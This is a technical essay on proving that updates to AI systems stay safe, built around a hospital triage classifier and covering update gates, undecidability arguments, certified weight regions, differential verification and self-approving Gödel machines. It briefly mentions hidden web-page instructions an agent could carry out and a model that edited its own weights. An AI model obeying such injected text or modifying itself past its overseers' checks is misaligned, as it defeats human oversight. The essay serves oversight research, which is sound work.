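A checker may run out of time, or two checkers may disagree. Drechsler and Plump record the evidence for and against a claim separately, which gives four possible values:

| Evidence for | Evidence against | Value | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Confirmed | Accepts |
| No | Yes | Refuted | Refuses |
| No | No | Unknown | Refuses |
| Yes | Yes | Inconsistent | Refuses |

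They prove that their invariants hold only if the gate accepts nothing except "confirmed". If it also accepted "unknown", for example, someone whose identity nobody had checked could change the policy. This is unsurprising, since the invariant already requires a confirmed identity, but a programmer could easily get it wrong. Suppose one checker reports a valid proof for the new triage classifier and another finds a patient for whom the classifier breaks the rule. A gate that checks only for a valid proof would accept the update.

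The three kinds of refusal call for different responses. After a refutation, the hospital can send the provider the patient case in which the rule was broken. If the result is unknown, it can give the checker more time, and if the results conflict, one of the checkers probably has a bug. Similarly, *Beyond Policy Engines* (2026) separates knowing that a required version has been revoked from being unable to find out, although both block the action. Merging the results too early loses this information. In the logic Drechsler and Plump use, joining "unknown" and "inconsistent" with "and" gives "refuted", even though nobody has refuted the update as a whole.

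Because the rule is this strict, a single objection turns "confirmed" into "inconsistent", so anyone whose evidence counts can block every update. Drechsler and Plump would restrict who may give evidence on each question and have a teacher settle conflicts within a fixed time.

### What no algorithm can decide

For programs in general, no gate can accept every safe update and refuse every unsafe one.

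The reason goes back to Alan Turing's *halting problem*. No program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If one could, somebody could write a program that runs the predictor on itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts. *Rice's theorem* extends this result to properties of what a program outputs for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

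To see why, start with a safe classifier q and any program M. Build a new classifier that, given a patient's record, first runs M and then, if M stops, answers as q would. If M stops, the new classifier gives the same answers as q, so it is safe. If M never stops, the classifier never answers, and the patient waits forever. Anybody who could always tell whether the new classifier was safe could therefore solve the halting problem. (If never answering counts as safe, the same argument works with an unsafe classifier in place of q.)

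*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends this to systems that modify themselves. An update rule is any computable procedure that turns one program into the next, where the new program's behaviour depends only on the old one's behaviour. A program keeps its status if it is safe both before and after the update, or unsafe both before and after. Suppose that a program that never answers is unsafe and stays unsafe, and that the update makes at least one safe program unsafe. Then some programs keep their status and others don't. Since whether a program keeps its status depends only on its behaviour, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

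Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be safe, even given that the current one is, but that doesn't follow, because the proof relies on a program that was unsafe from the start. In the paper's own example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the update keeps only the answer to input 0. The update makes every safe program unsafe, so anyone who knows that the current version is safe also knows that the next one won't be.

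The conclusion also holds for other update rules. Suppose the possible patient records are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a classifier is safe if it answers all of them. One classifier, on record n, runs a program M for n steps, then answers "low" if M has stopped and "high" if it hasn't. It always answers, so it is safe. The update produces a version that, on record n, first repeats the old classifier's work on every record up to n. It hangs if it finds a "low" and otherwise answers as before. The new version is safe if and only if M never stops, and no algorithm can decide that for every M.

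Other undecidability results support the same conclusion. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* that any sufficiently expressive AI system will show undecidable behaviour. Such results concern methods that must work for every system, so it may still be possible to prove a particular system safe.

### Systems built to stop

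Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept Rice's theorem and propose building new systems instead of trying to judge arbitrary ones. The new systems would be made from parts that provably have the desired property, combined in ways that preserve it. Every system would also have to stop after a limited number of steps. An ordinary neural network already does, because it performs a fixed number of operations per answer. A language model that runs in a loop until its own output signals the end may not, so they would add a counter that ends the run.

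If a system always stops and its inputs have a fixed size, testing every input is possible in principle, but there are usually too many. A triage record with ten eight-bit facts has 2⁸⁰ possible values, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 38 million years to test them all. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a decidable question can still be impractical to answer, and that a system that always stops can still be unsafe.

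They also propose checking each answer as it comes out, which takes less work. A "judge" program checks the input and the answer, and if the answer fails, the system returns one that is known to pass. For the oxygen rule, the judge can change the answer to high whenever the classifier marks a patient with very low oxygen as low priority. A timer can also give the patient a high priority if the classifier doesn't answer within a second. As long as no update changes the judge or the timer, the provider can retrain the classifier however it likes, and no patient with very low oxygen will get a low priority.

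Few requirements are this easy to enforce. The severity rule compares two possible records, so a judge that sees one answer at a time can't enforce it. To enforce the 2% limit, a judge would already have to know which patients were urgent, and the hospital wants the classifier to find that out.

A gate can check each candidate system before switching it on, so it doesn't have to certify in advance every system that might follow. Gumbau Mezquita correctly objects that testing one finite system doesn't give a guarantee for all the finite systems it might turn into, and that no algorithm can certify all of those at once. The paper's other objection is more serious for a gate, because checking even one finite system can be impractically slow.

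### Refusing what nobody can prove

A gate can accept only updates that have a proof of safety. If its assumptions hold, it never accepts an unsafe update. By Rice's theorem, such a gate must refuse some safe programs if it always finishes, because otherwise it would correctly decide safety for every program.

The check on w₁ works because Rice's theorem concerns what a program does, while the sign of a weight is part of how the program is written. A program can read that sign, and if it isn't negative, the claim about every patient follows. A neural network needs a more elaborate check, such as whether its weights lie in a region where the property has already been proved.

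This also answers part of Gumbau Mezquita's case against supervision. The paper argues that a weak supervisor sees only a finite sample of behaviour, which a system can pass while misbehaving elsewhere, and that a supervisor strong enough to avoid this would need a supervisor of its own. But the program that reads w₁ doesn't sample behaviour at all. It is far simpler than the classifier, and its verdict covers every patient. A proof checker can likewise be much simpler than the system that found the proof. (A system that uses proofs to approve its own successors, such as a Gödel machine, faces a further problem about trusting its own reasoning.)

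The gate also rejects some good updates. Suppose severity runs from 1 to 5, w₁ is −0.001, the other terms always add up to a multiple of 0.1, and the threshold is 0.25. Severity can lower the total by at most 0.005, too little to move any patient across the threshold. The update satisfies the specification, but the gate rejects it because w₁ is negative. A more thorough checker could accept it. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that the undecidability theorem need not apply if designers allow only a small, fixed set of changes, but regards the lost capacity for self-improvement as the drawback. This loss is small for a classifier retrained weekly but could be very large for a system that redesigns its own algorithms, and no theorem gives its size.

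Refusing an update isn't always safe either. The predecessor will still satisfy the severity rule, which covers all patients. But it may no longer meet the 2% limit, as happened to the frozen classifier when older patients began to arrive. The last row of the hospital's table therefore sets a time limit on keeping the predecessor.

### When the proof is valid and the system still fails

A specification can leave out something its writers cared about. Drechsler and Plump searched 6,262 possible states of their system and more than 72 million steps between them, and found no violation of their six invariants. But they also counted 21,708 steps in which the system used a tool or exported data without confirmation of the instruction's source, which no invariant forbade. For example, a web page could contain hidden instructions, and a learner with a valid permit could carry them out. When they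 added a requirement to confirm the source, the count fell to zero.

A proof can also rest on false assumptions about the system's environment. *Formal Raising* (2026) acknowledges that a system can reason correctly and still cause a bad outcome if it wrongly predicts the consequences of its actions. The triage proof assumes that a higher score means a sicker patient. On some scales, such as the Emergency Severity Index, 1 is the most urgent. If the hospital switched to one of these, the proof would remain valid, but it would now guarantee that being less ill never lowers a patient's priority.

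Both kinds of error occur in professionally verified software. CE Labs develops libcrux, a cryptographic library, and has proved parts of it correct. According to Symbolic Software (2026), one libcrux component produced different outputs on different machines. CE Labs later wrote that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software then reported three, two in the mathematical specification and one in a correctness proof documented as complete.

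The checker may also be faulty. To test theirs, Drechsler and Plump planted errors in copies of the gate and ran the search again. The search caught a gate that accepted inconsistent evidence. It did not detect the removal of one of two checks on a deadline, because the remaining check still enforced the deadline. The hospital could similarly test its checker every Monday by giving it a version with w₁ = −0.2 and confirming that the checker rejects it.

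### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how the possibility of a mistake changes a risk estimate. They were writing about catastrophes that experts consider extremely unlikely, and their test case was the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. A report that gives a very low risk really gives P(X | A), the probability of X if A is true. The full probability is

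P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A),

where ¬A means that the argument is flawed. Suppose the report puts the risk at one in a billion, there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and the chance of catastrophe in that case is also one in 1,000. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million. That is a thousand times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

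If A is a proof that X can't happen, P(X | A) is zero and only the second term remains. Earlier, q was the probability that something all the proofs rely on is wrong, and the risk over any number of proved updates was at most q. The risk equals q only if a flaw always leads to a violation. If q is 1% and a flaw leads to a violation one time in ten, the risk is 0.1%.

Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, uncertainty about an argument can lower the risk as easily as raise it, but when an estimate is close to zero, almost any correction raises it. The correction matters much less for larger risks. A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw makes little difference to a test that already has a 1% chance of approving an unsafe version.

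It is hard to know how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious errors is probably higher. A sign check is much simpler than a biomedical paper, so these figures are only a rough guide to the risk of error in the hospital's proof.

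They also divide A into three parts: that the background theory is adequate (T), that the model of this particular case is adequate (M), and that the calculations are correct (C). If calculation errors are independent of the rest,

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

For the triage proof, the theory is ordinary arithmetic, the model includes the specification and the assumptions about the hospital, and the calculation is the checker's work. With invented probabilities of 0.9999 for T, 0.98 for M and 0.999 for C, P(A) is about 0.979, so the chance of a flaw is 2.1%. A perfect checker would reduce that chance only to 2.0%, while halving the chance of a wrong model would reduce it to 1.1%.

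A second, independent argument also reduces the chance of being wrong. But if two teams write separate checkers for the same specification, the second checker protects the hospital only against mistakes in checking.

### What changes now that AI systems find proofs

In October 2026 OpenAI published more than 700 manuscripts of AI-written mathematics. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about the limits of efficient computation, with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof, according to thezvi in *New Math from OpenAI*. In November a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859. The proof's Lean code is about 17.4 million lines long, according to *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente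 făcute cu AI*, a Romanian news report on computer scientist Scott Aaronson's reaction.

This makes it much easier to find proofs. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to take over the two hard steps in making proof-carrying code, which are writing code that meets a specification and proving that it does. A gate should now block fewer safe updates for lack of a proof. Rice's theorem still applies, since an AI system is itself a program, and some claims about a large neural network may have no proof short enough to find or check.

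People can rely on the result without reading all 17 million lines of the proof. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out that a checker settles whether a candidate proof is correct however the AI system arrived at it, even by a lucky guess. The checker does not settle whether the formal statement correctly represents the world.

People still have to check that the statement is the one they meant. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the accompanying paper, though Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem by a different proof. OpenAI also announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle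 physics, "exists" in a mathematical sense. The physicist Peter Woit complained in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* that OpenAI had not said exactly what "exists" meant.

These were famous problems, and experts around the world were ready to compare the formal statements with what mathematicians had meant, but a hospital's specification may have only a few readers. Tegmark and Omohundro would have people write specifications, with AI systems helping them notice what they have left out. If the hospital no longer has to put much effort into finding proofs, its reviewers can use the time to question the specification and check on the ward whether the assumptions about the environment are true.

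## Proving that a neural network update preserves a property

The sign of w₁ is enough to check the rule for the simple triage classifier because its score is a single sum. In a neural network, a higher severity score changes many hidden units, some of which raise the output and some of which lower it, so whether the rule holds depends on all the weights together. Before retraining, the provider can prove that every weight setting in a region meets the specification, then keep every update inside that region. Alternatively, it can prove after retraining that the new network stays close to the old one.

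### A safe region of weights

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, describe a way to find such a region in advance. Let θ stand for all the network's weights, and let φ(θ, x) be 1 if a network with those weights misses urgent patient x and 0 if it doesn't. The miss rate is the average of φ over all urgent patients, written E[φ(θ, x)]. A *locally invariant domain* is a region R of weight settings, all in one piece and containing the current weights, such that

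E[φ(θ′, x)] ≤ 0.02 for every θ′ in R.

If the current weights meet the requirement, they form such a region by themselves, but that region allows no updates. The provider therefore wants a large one.

The simplest kind of region is a box, which gives each weight its own permitted range. Suppose the box allows w₁ to lie between 1.9 and 2.1 and w₂ between −1.1 and −0.9, and retraining produces w₁ = 2.3 and w₂ = −1. The provider *projects* this update into the box by moving it to the nearest permitted setting, which lowers w₁ to 2.1 and leaves w₂ unchanged. The result meets the requirement whatever the training method or data, even if somebody tampered with the data. The hospital's gate only has to check that every weight is in its range.

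The projection also discards part of what the network has just learned. The definition doesn't guarantee that the projected version will do well on new patients, and no definition could, because nobody knows in advance what the new data will be.

### Interval bound propagation

A box contains infinitely many settings, so nobody can test them all. *Interval bound propagation* instead computes a range that must contain every output the box allows. Take a single neuron with the box above and a patient with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2:

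- w₁x₁ lies between 1.9 × 3 = 5.7 and 2.1 × 3 = 6.3
- w₂x₂ lies between −1.1 × 2 = −2.2 and −0.9 × 2 = −1.8
- the sum lies between 5.7 − 2.2 = 3.5 and 6.3 − 1.8 = 4.5

The ReLU step leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the output is also between 3.5 and 4.5. If the classifier gives high priority to every score of at least 3, all settings in the box classify this patient correctly. If the threshold were 4, some settings would not give the patient high priority.

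The provider repeats this for each urgent patient in a sample and counts those whom at least one setting in the box could miss. If the count is 12 out of 1,000, no setting in the box misses more than 12 of them. The true worst case may be fewer than 12, because different settings may miss different patients and a real network has only one setting. The calculation takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally.

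The ranges get looser in deeper networks. Suppose two neurons in the next layer each copy the output above, and the final layer subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always 0, but the method uses only the range of each copy, 3.5 to 4.5, so it puts the difference between −1 and 1. Such errors can build up over the many layers of a deep network. A change to an early layer passes through all the later ones, so it loosens the final bounds most, and the box can allow only very small changes to that layer. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that in a deep enough network the early layers may in effect be frozen.

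### Finding a region worth having

To find a large box, their algorithm tries to maximise

size of box + λ × (0.02 − worst-case miss rate on the sample).

The algorithm alternates between moving the edges of the box and adjusting λ, the weight on violations, which grows as long as the box breaks the limit. The number of missed patients changes only in jumps, so it can't be used to work out which way to move an edge. The search instead uses a smooth substitute based on the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. The final certificate uses the actual count.

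A smaller box can be more useful than the largest one. In one test, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that left the network best able to learn a second task had appeared early in the search. Later growth seemed to go mostly to weights that hardly affect the output. The method therefore saves boxes during the search and chooses among them when an update arrives.

It also helps to know what the next update will be about. In one test, a network that had learned one pair of handwritten digits had to learn another. Its accuracy on the second pair averaged 20% with the plain search and 73% when a small sample of the new digits guided the search. Guidance based only on the old digits gave at most 39%, and results in all these tests varied widely between runs. A triage provider could use such a sample only once an outbreak has begun.

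If the network has to satisfy requirements for several tasks, the provider computes a box for each and keeps the overlap. If one box allows w₁ to range from 1.9 to 2.1 and another from 2.05 to 2.4, only 2.05 to 2.1 remains. Each new task can shrink the overlap but never enlarge it. A provider that has kept some of the old records can avoid this restriction by computing a new box around the current weights that satisfies all the requirements together.

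### What the experiments found

The main tests concern *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network that learns a new task loses its ability to do earlier ones. In Split-MNIST, a network with only three layers learns the ten handwritten digits two at a time. In the hardest version, where the network has to choose among all the digits seen so far, the boxes worked about as well as established methods for reducing forgetting, which come with no guarantee. With 15,000 stored samples, the boxes also beat A-GEM, an established method that stores old samples. Training on two tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 to search for the box, compared with 16 for ordinary training.

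For Split-CIFAR10, which uses small photographs, the team trained a larger network, ResNet18, on the first task and then updated only its final layer. When the task was to tell animals from other things, accuracy was consistently higher than with the other methods, but the guaranteed accuracy was lower than what those methods achieved. This is expected, because the guarantee has to hold for the worst setting in the box, while accuracy is measured at only one.

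The team also trained a single layer to recognise hate speech from the lists of numbers that language models from OpenAI, Voyage and other companies use to represent text. They then updated that layer on five other hate-speech datasets. In a similar test, they took a classifier that judges whether English text is positive, neutral or negative and updated it for other languages. In both tests, the certificates guaranteed a useful level of accuracy on the original task, sometimes with a small loss of accuracy on the new one.

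These proofs cover the added layer and assume that the language model underneath stays fixed. If a company replaces that model without notice, the added layer receives different numbers for the same text, and the certificate no longer applies, even if all the added layer's weights are still within their certified ranges.

### The statistical step inside the proof

The count of 12 in 1,000 is a proved fact about those 1,000 patients, but the 2% requirement is about all urgent patients. Let g(x) be 1 if the interval calculation finds that some setting in the box could miss patient x, and 0 otherwise. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − β, the true average of g is above its average on N independent records by no more than

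√(ln(1/β) / 2N).

With 10,000 records and a β of 0.001, this correction is about 1.9 percentage points, so the provider could have at most 14 possible misses and still certify a 2% miss rate. With 3,500 records, the correction is 3.1 points, and even zero possible misses would not be enough. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues draw 200 samples per task when they recompute a box from stored data. With that many samples, the correction would be 13 points.

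Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound when the miss rate is close to zero. The exact calculation behind the 228-patient test gives a much tighter one. If the box could miss none of 342 randomly chosen patients, the provider can claim a miss rate below 2% with the same 99.9% confidence.

One certificate covers every later update that stays in the box. No setting in the box can have a true miss rate above the average of g, so unless that one sample was misleading, all the versions are safe, whether there are five or 500. The hospital doesn't have to use part of its error budget every Monday. The provider can also train on the certifying records afterwards, because the certificate already covers every setting in the box.

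But all this requires fixing the box before drawing the certifying sample. Hoeffding's inequality assumes that g does not depend on the records used to average it. The search widens the box for as long as the records allow, so it favours boxes that happen to look safe on those records. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say the evaluation data should be held out from training, but that is not enough if the search then uses the same data. Their published algorithm trains the network and searches for the box on the same dataset, and it has no separate step that draws new data for the certificate. The certificate from the algorithm as written is therefore weaker than the formula suggests.

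To fix this, the provider searches with one set of records and counts possible misses on another. If it will choose later among k saved boxes, it divides β by k. With 10,000 records, this raises the correction from 1.9 points for one box to 2.1 for ten and 2.4 for a hundred.

Fresh records do not help if they come from the wrong population. A box certified on an ordinary month's patients may even do harm during an outbreak, by excluding the weights suited to it.

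### Reasoning about the difference between two networks

A provider that has already retrained the network can use *differential verification*, which bounds how far the new network's output can be from the old network's for every input in a stated region. This method doesn't require a sample of patients.

Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 2 in the old network and by 2.01 in the new one, and the input lies between 0 and 10. The old output lies between 0 and 20 and the new one between 0 and 20.1. Subtracting these ranges puts the difference anywhere from −20.1 to 20, which is useless. But the difference is just (2 − 2.01)x, which lies between −0.1 and 0. Differential verification therefore follows the difference itself through the network. If the old layer has weights W₁ and input x, and the new layer has weights W₂ and a slightly different input y, then

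W₁x − W₂y = W₁(x − y) + (W₁ − W₂)y.

The term W₁(x − y) carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and (W₁ − W₂)y adds the difference this layer introduces. Both stay small if retraining has barely changed the weights.

VeryDiff, a tool by Teuber and colleagues, describes the possible values with *zonotopes*, shapes that record how several quantities vary together. A zonotope would show that the two copied neurons in the earlier example always cancel. On networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, VeryDiff proved that outputs stayed within a tolerance in 150 cases, compared with 121 for α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier. VeryDiff was typically 15 times faster on problems that both solved. On digit-recognition networks, VeryDiff proved 352 cases and α,β-CROWN proved 175, but α,β-CROWN found inputs that break the tolerance in 110 cases, compared with 62 for VeryDiff.

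### Agreement where the old network was confident

A hospital usually cares less about scores than about whether each patient gets the same priority. Tracking the difference between the old and new networks' scores doesn't directly help prove that. If the old network's two highest scores for a patient were almost tied, a tiny change can swap them, and any large region of inputs contains near-ties. The claim that the two networks agree on every input in such a region is therefore usually false, as well as hard to prove.

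Teuber and colleagues therefore require agreement only on inputs where the old network's confidence was at least some level c. The network gets its confidence from its scores through a standard formula called softmax, and a confidence of c or more implies that the winning score leads every other by at least

ln(c / (1 − c)).

For c = 0.9, the lead is ln 9, or about 2.2. Suppose the triage network gives one score for "high" and one for "low", and the provider proves that retraining changed neither score by more than 1 for any record in the region. The lead then shrank by at most 2, so every patient in the region whom the old network rated with 90% confidence keeps the same priority.

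The proof doesn't cover patients about whom the old network was unsure, and they may need checking most. If the old network was confident but wrong about a patient, the new one will assign the same wrong priority. And if the new network is less confident than the old one, next week's proof may cover fewer patients, so it is safer to keep comparing updates with the baseline.

On networks that sort particle collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, VeryDiff proved this kind of agreement in 77 cases and α,β-CROWN in 18. For three of the networks, the guarantees are almost empty, because both tools could prove agreement only where the old network was at least 99.99999% confident.

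The provider would have to repeat most of this work every week. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) looks at how much of one verification run can be reused in the next. Changing the weights affects most of the constraints that describe the network, and even a small change can alter which units are active. Proving the property for a box of weights avoids this problem because the provider does the proof only once.

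### Compressed networks and rules about two patients

Developers often shrink a network by deleting units, so the old and new versions have different shapes. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) handles this by treating each deleted unit as one that always outputs zero. It requires the two networks' outputs to agree within the tolerance only on a stated share of inputs. In a small example, taking account of how little the difference between outputs usually varies raises the guaranteed share from 14% to 24%. Direct calculation for a single input shows that the same bounds imply 78%, so the method's guarantee is much weaker than it could be. The share also depends on an assumed distribution of inputs, such as one in which all values in a range are equally likely, so a guarantee for 99% of that range does not guarantee agreement for 99% of patients.

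The severity rule compares two records, one with a higher severity score than the other, so a proof has to follow both through the same network. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) adapts VeryDiff to a related rule, that two similar inputs must get the same answer whenever the network is confident about both. Earlier tools for this rule could handle about 15 ReLU units, and the adapted version can handle 500. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gets tighter bounds by splitting the problem into cases, according to which of the two inputs gives a particular unit the larger value. Its tests covered 817 problems with small standard networks, and the method can still fail to prove a rule that the network satisfies.

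### How large a network can be

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won the annual contest for verifiers again, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108. Verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers counted one answer from α,β-CROWN as wrong or missing its evidence, and 94 from another tool, NeuralSAT. They hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

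The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million weights, but the problems set for it are narrow. Each is to determine whether small changes to the pixels of one photograph, in some cases to a single pixel, can change the network's answer. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are much harder to verify. The two networks in the test devoted to them have two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights, and their designers shrank them to make the problems manageable. The 27-billion-weight model that edited its own weights is about 355,000 times larger. Other tests include larger networks with transformer parts, but these have only four or five inputs.

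| Update | What a provider can prove today | What the proof takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| New final layer on a frozen network | Accuracy stays above a floor for every setting in a box | A fresh sample from the right population; no change to the frozen part |
| Retraining of a small network | Scores stay within a tolerance, or confident answers stay the same, for all inputs in a region | Real inputs fall in that region |
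| Compression of a small network | Scores stay within a tolerance on a stated share of inputs | Real inputs follow the assumed distribution |
| Fine-tuning of a frontier language model | Nothing useful about its conduct | – |

A triage provider that wants a guarantee should therefore use a small network, or freeze a large one and retrain only its last layer.

Faster verifiers alone would not fill the last row. The competition includes a text test in which a classifier must recognise, for example, when somebody is asking whether they are talking to a machine. The verified network has 128 hidden units and receives 30 numbers that a separate language model computes from the sentence. The proof covers every point in a box around the numbers for some known rewordings of a question. It does not cover the language model, and a new rewording may fall outside the box. To prove something about a chatbot's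 conduct, somebody would first have to define precisely which conversations count as, say, helping to build a weapon, and nobody knows how to write that as a condition on numbers.

For models of frontier size, engineers prove properties of the programs that train them, not of the models' behavior. For example, TrainVerify, a tool from Zhan and colleagues, checks that splitting a training run across many machines leaves the intended calculation unchanged. A training run can be executed perfectly and still produce a model that gives dangerous answers.

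## Proof when the system approves its own successors

The hospital decides whether to install each new triage classifier, but a system that modifies itself may have to decide alone whether to install its successor, using its own methods of proof. The successor it judges will approve further successors by reasoning that nobody can check in advance.

### The Gödel machine

The best-known design for such a system is the Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. Schmidhuber (2005), in *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners*, describes it as a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher, which looks for useful rewrites. The proof searcher works from six groups of axioms:

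- how the hardware changes from one step to the next
- the rewards and costs of inputs, outputs and computing time
- whatever the designers know about the environment, which may be only that it follows some unknown probability distribution
- standard arithmetic, probability theory and rules for handling strings of symbols
- the machine's initial state, including its complete code
- the utility function, which defines what the machine should maximise

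The searcher runs many small programs that build proofs. They can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording what the machine's memory currently contains, so they can't insert an invalid step. Shorter programs usually get more time. In phase i of the search, a program with prior probability P gets up to 2ⁱ × P steps, so one with probability 1/8 gets up to 1 step in phase 3 and up to 128 in phase 10.

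Each program can also put forward a rewrite. The machine adopts the rewrite once it has a proof of the *target theorem*:

u(switch to the rewrite at time t) > u(keep the current code at time t).

Here u is expected utility, typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life. The rewrite then takes control and may replace everything, including the proof searcher. In the terms used for the hospital, a Gödel machine has no protected verification layer. Schmidhuber counts this as an advantage because the machine can speed up every part of itself.

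Keeping the current code means continuing to search, so the right-hand side already includes the value of any better rewrite the machine might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that every accepted rewrite is "globally optimal". But this means only that adopting the rewrite is better than waiting for this searcher to find something else, given these axioms and assuming they are consistent. A far better rewrite may exist, but the machine has to ignore it unless it can prove that the rewrite is useful.

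### Expected utility inside a proof

The target theorem compares expected values, so its proof can make use of probabilities. Suppose a machine has 1,000 steps left, and continuing to search is worth 1,000 units of reward in expectation. A rewrite would take 50 steps to install. After that it would earn 1.2 units per step in one kind of environment and 0.9 in another, and the axioms give the first kind a probability of 70%. The expected value of switching is

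950 × (0.7 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 1,054.5.

That is more than 1,000, so the machine can prove the target theorem, and it switches. The proof is certain given the axioms, but there is still a 30% chance that the machine will earn only 855 units. The 70% figure has to come from data. If the true probability of the first kind of environment is 40%, switching is worth only 969 units and was a mistake, even though every step of the proof is valid.

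### Löb's theorem

A Gödel machine might rewrite itself into another Gödel machine, which will accept further rewrites whenever it finds proofs for them. Ideally, the first machine would prove before switching that whatever the second one proves is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a theorem that rules this out when both machines use the same theory (the same axioms and rules of inference), which is the most natural case.

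Let T be a theory that includes basic arithmetic, and let φ be any statement. *Löb's theorem* is:

If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T proves φ.

So T can vouch for its own proofs of φ only if it can already prove φ outright. One can derive this from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true". Make a new theory, T′, by adding the axiom "φ is false" to T.
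2. T′ then proves that T does not prove φ.
3. If T′ were inconsistent, the assumption that φ is false would lead to a contradiction in T, so T would prove φ. T′ can reproduce this argument. Together with step 2, it gives a proof in T′ that T′ is consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem, T′ must therefore be inconsistent. So T proves φ.

### Why an agent cannot approve its own copy

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) work out what this means for an agent that acts on proofs. The agent has a default action, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. It takes a suggested action only if the suggestion comes with a proof in T that the action is at least as good as the default.

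Now suppose the suggestion is to build a successor that works in the same way. The successor will either take its own default action, which is fine, or take an action that T proves to be at least as good. To approve the successor, the agent has to know that the second case is fine too. So for every action a that the successor might take, it needs to prove

if T proves "a is at least as good as the default", then a is at least as good as the default.

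By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if T already proves that a is at least as good as the default. The agent needs a proof for every a, including the most destructive action available, and a theory that proved every action at least as good as the default would be useless for telling good actions from bad ones. An agent with a sensible theory therefore can't approve the successor by this argument, even if the successor is an exact copy. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this *Löbian obstacle* in their 2013 draft on tiling agents.

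Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines face the same obstacle and a further one. To switch to new code, the machine must prove that switching is strictly better than keeping its current code. But it can't prove that its own theory is consistent, and an inconsistent theory proves every statement. The machine therefore can't rule out that its current code would later accept any policy at all, including, by luck, the best one, so it can't prove that switching is strictly better. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes the consistency that the machine can't prove.

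Some rewrites may escape this argument. If a rewrite only makes the same computation run twice as fast, the machine might be able to prove that the new version will do the same things as the old one, only sooner. It would not need to prove that those actions are wise. One of Schmidhuber's examples of an easy proof involves a rewrite of this kind.

The hospital doesn't face the Löbian obstacle, because it checks each proof as it arrives. Its staff believe that arithmetic is sound, and they don't need the checker to prove it. A commenter on *Seeking collaborators*, a post about a research programme on tiling agents, similarly suggests that a learning AI system might keep one fixed level that it never rewrites and still become very powerful.

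But checking every proof can be impractical. In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, Weaver (2013) imagines a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it in the same theory. When the assistant reports that it has proved A, the machine can conclude only that A is provable, not that A is true, even though it knows the assistant reasons correctly. To act on A, the machine has to check the whole proof itself, and the proof might be astronomically long.

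The problem remains when memory and time are limited, as long as the proof search is large enough. Löb's theorem is about proofs of any length, but Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version for limited searches, which *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) restates. Let φ[k] be a statement about a number k. Suppose T proves, for all large enough k, that if a search limited to size k finds a proof of φ[k], then φ[k] is true. Then for all large enough k, such a search does find a proof of φ[k].

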